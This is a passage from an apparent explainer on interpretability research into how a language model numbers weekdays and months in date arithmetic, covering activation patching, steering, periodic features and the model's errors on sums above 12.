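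Weekdays are the least settled case. Patching into plain sums suggests that the model counts Monday as 5, but steering works best if Saturday is 0, which would make Monday 2. For weekdays, the model also seems to rely mainly on periods 2, 5 and 10. These periods give only the last digit of a sum, so they can't distinguish 6 from 16, which stand for different days. Feucht and colleagues call this "messy" and don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

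The missing conversion is the most serious gap because most of the mistakes seem to arise there. In the original set of 288 questions about months, the model correctly answered every question with a sum up to 12, but only 55% of the rest. For "twenty months after October", the account predicts an intermediate sum of 30, but not which wrong month the model will name. For larger sums, the wrong answers tend to miss the right month by a regular amount, which a description of the conversion would have to explain.
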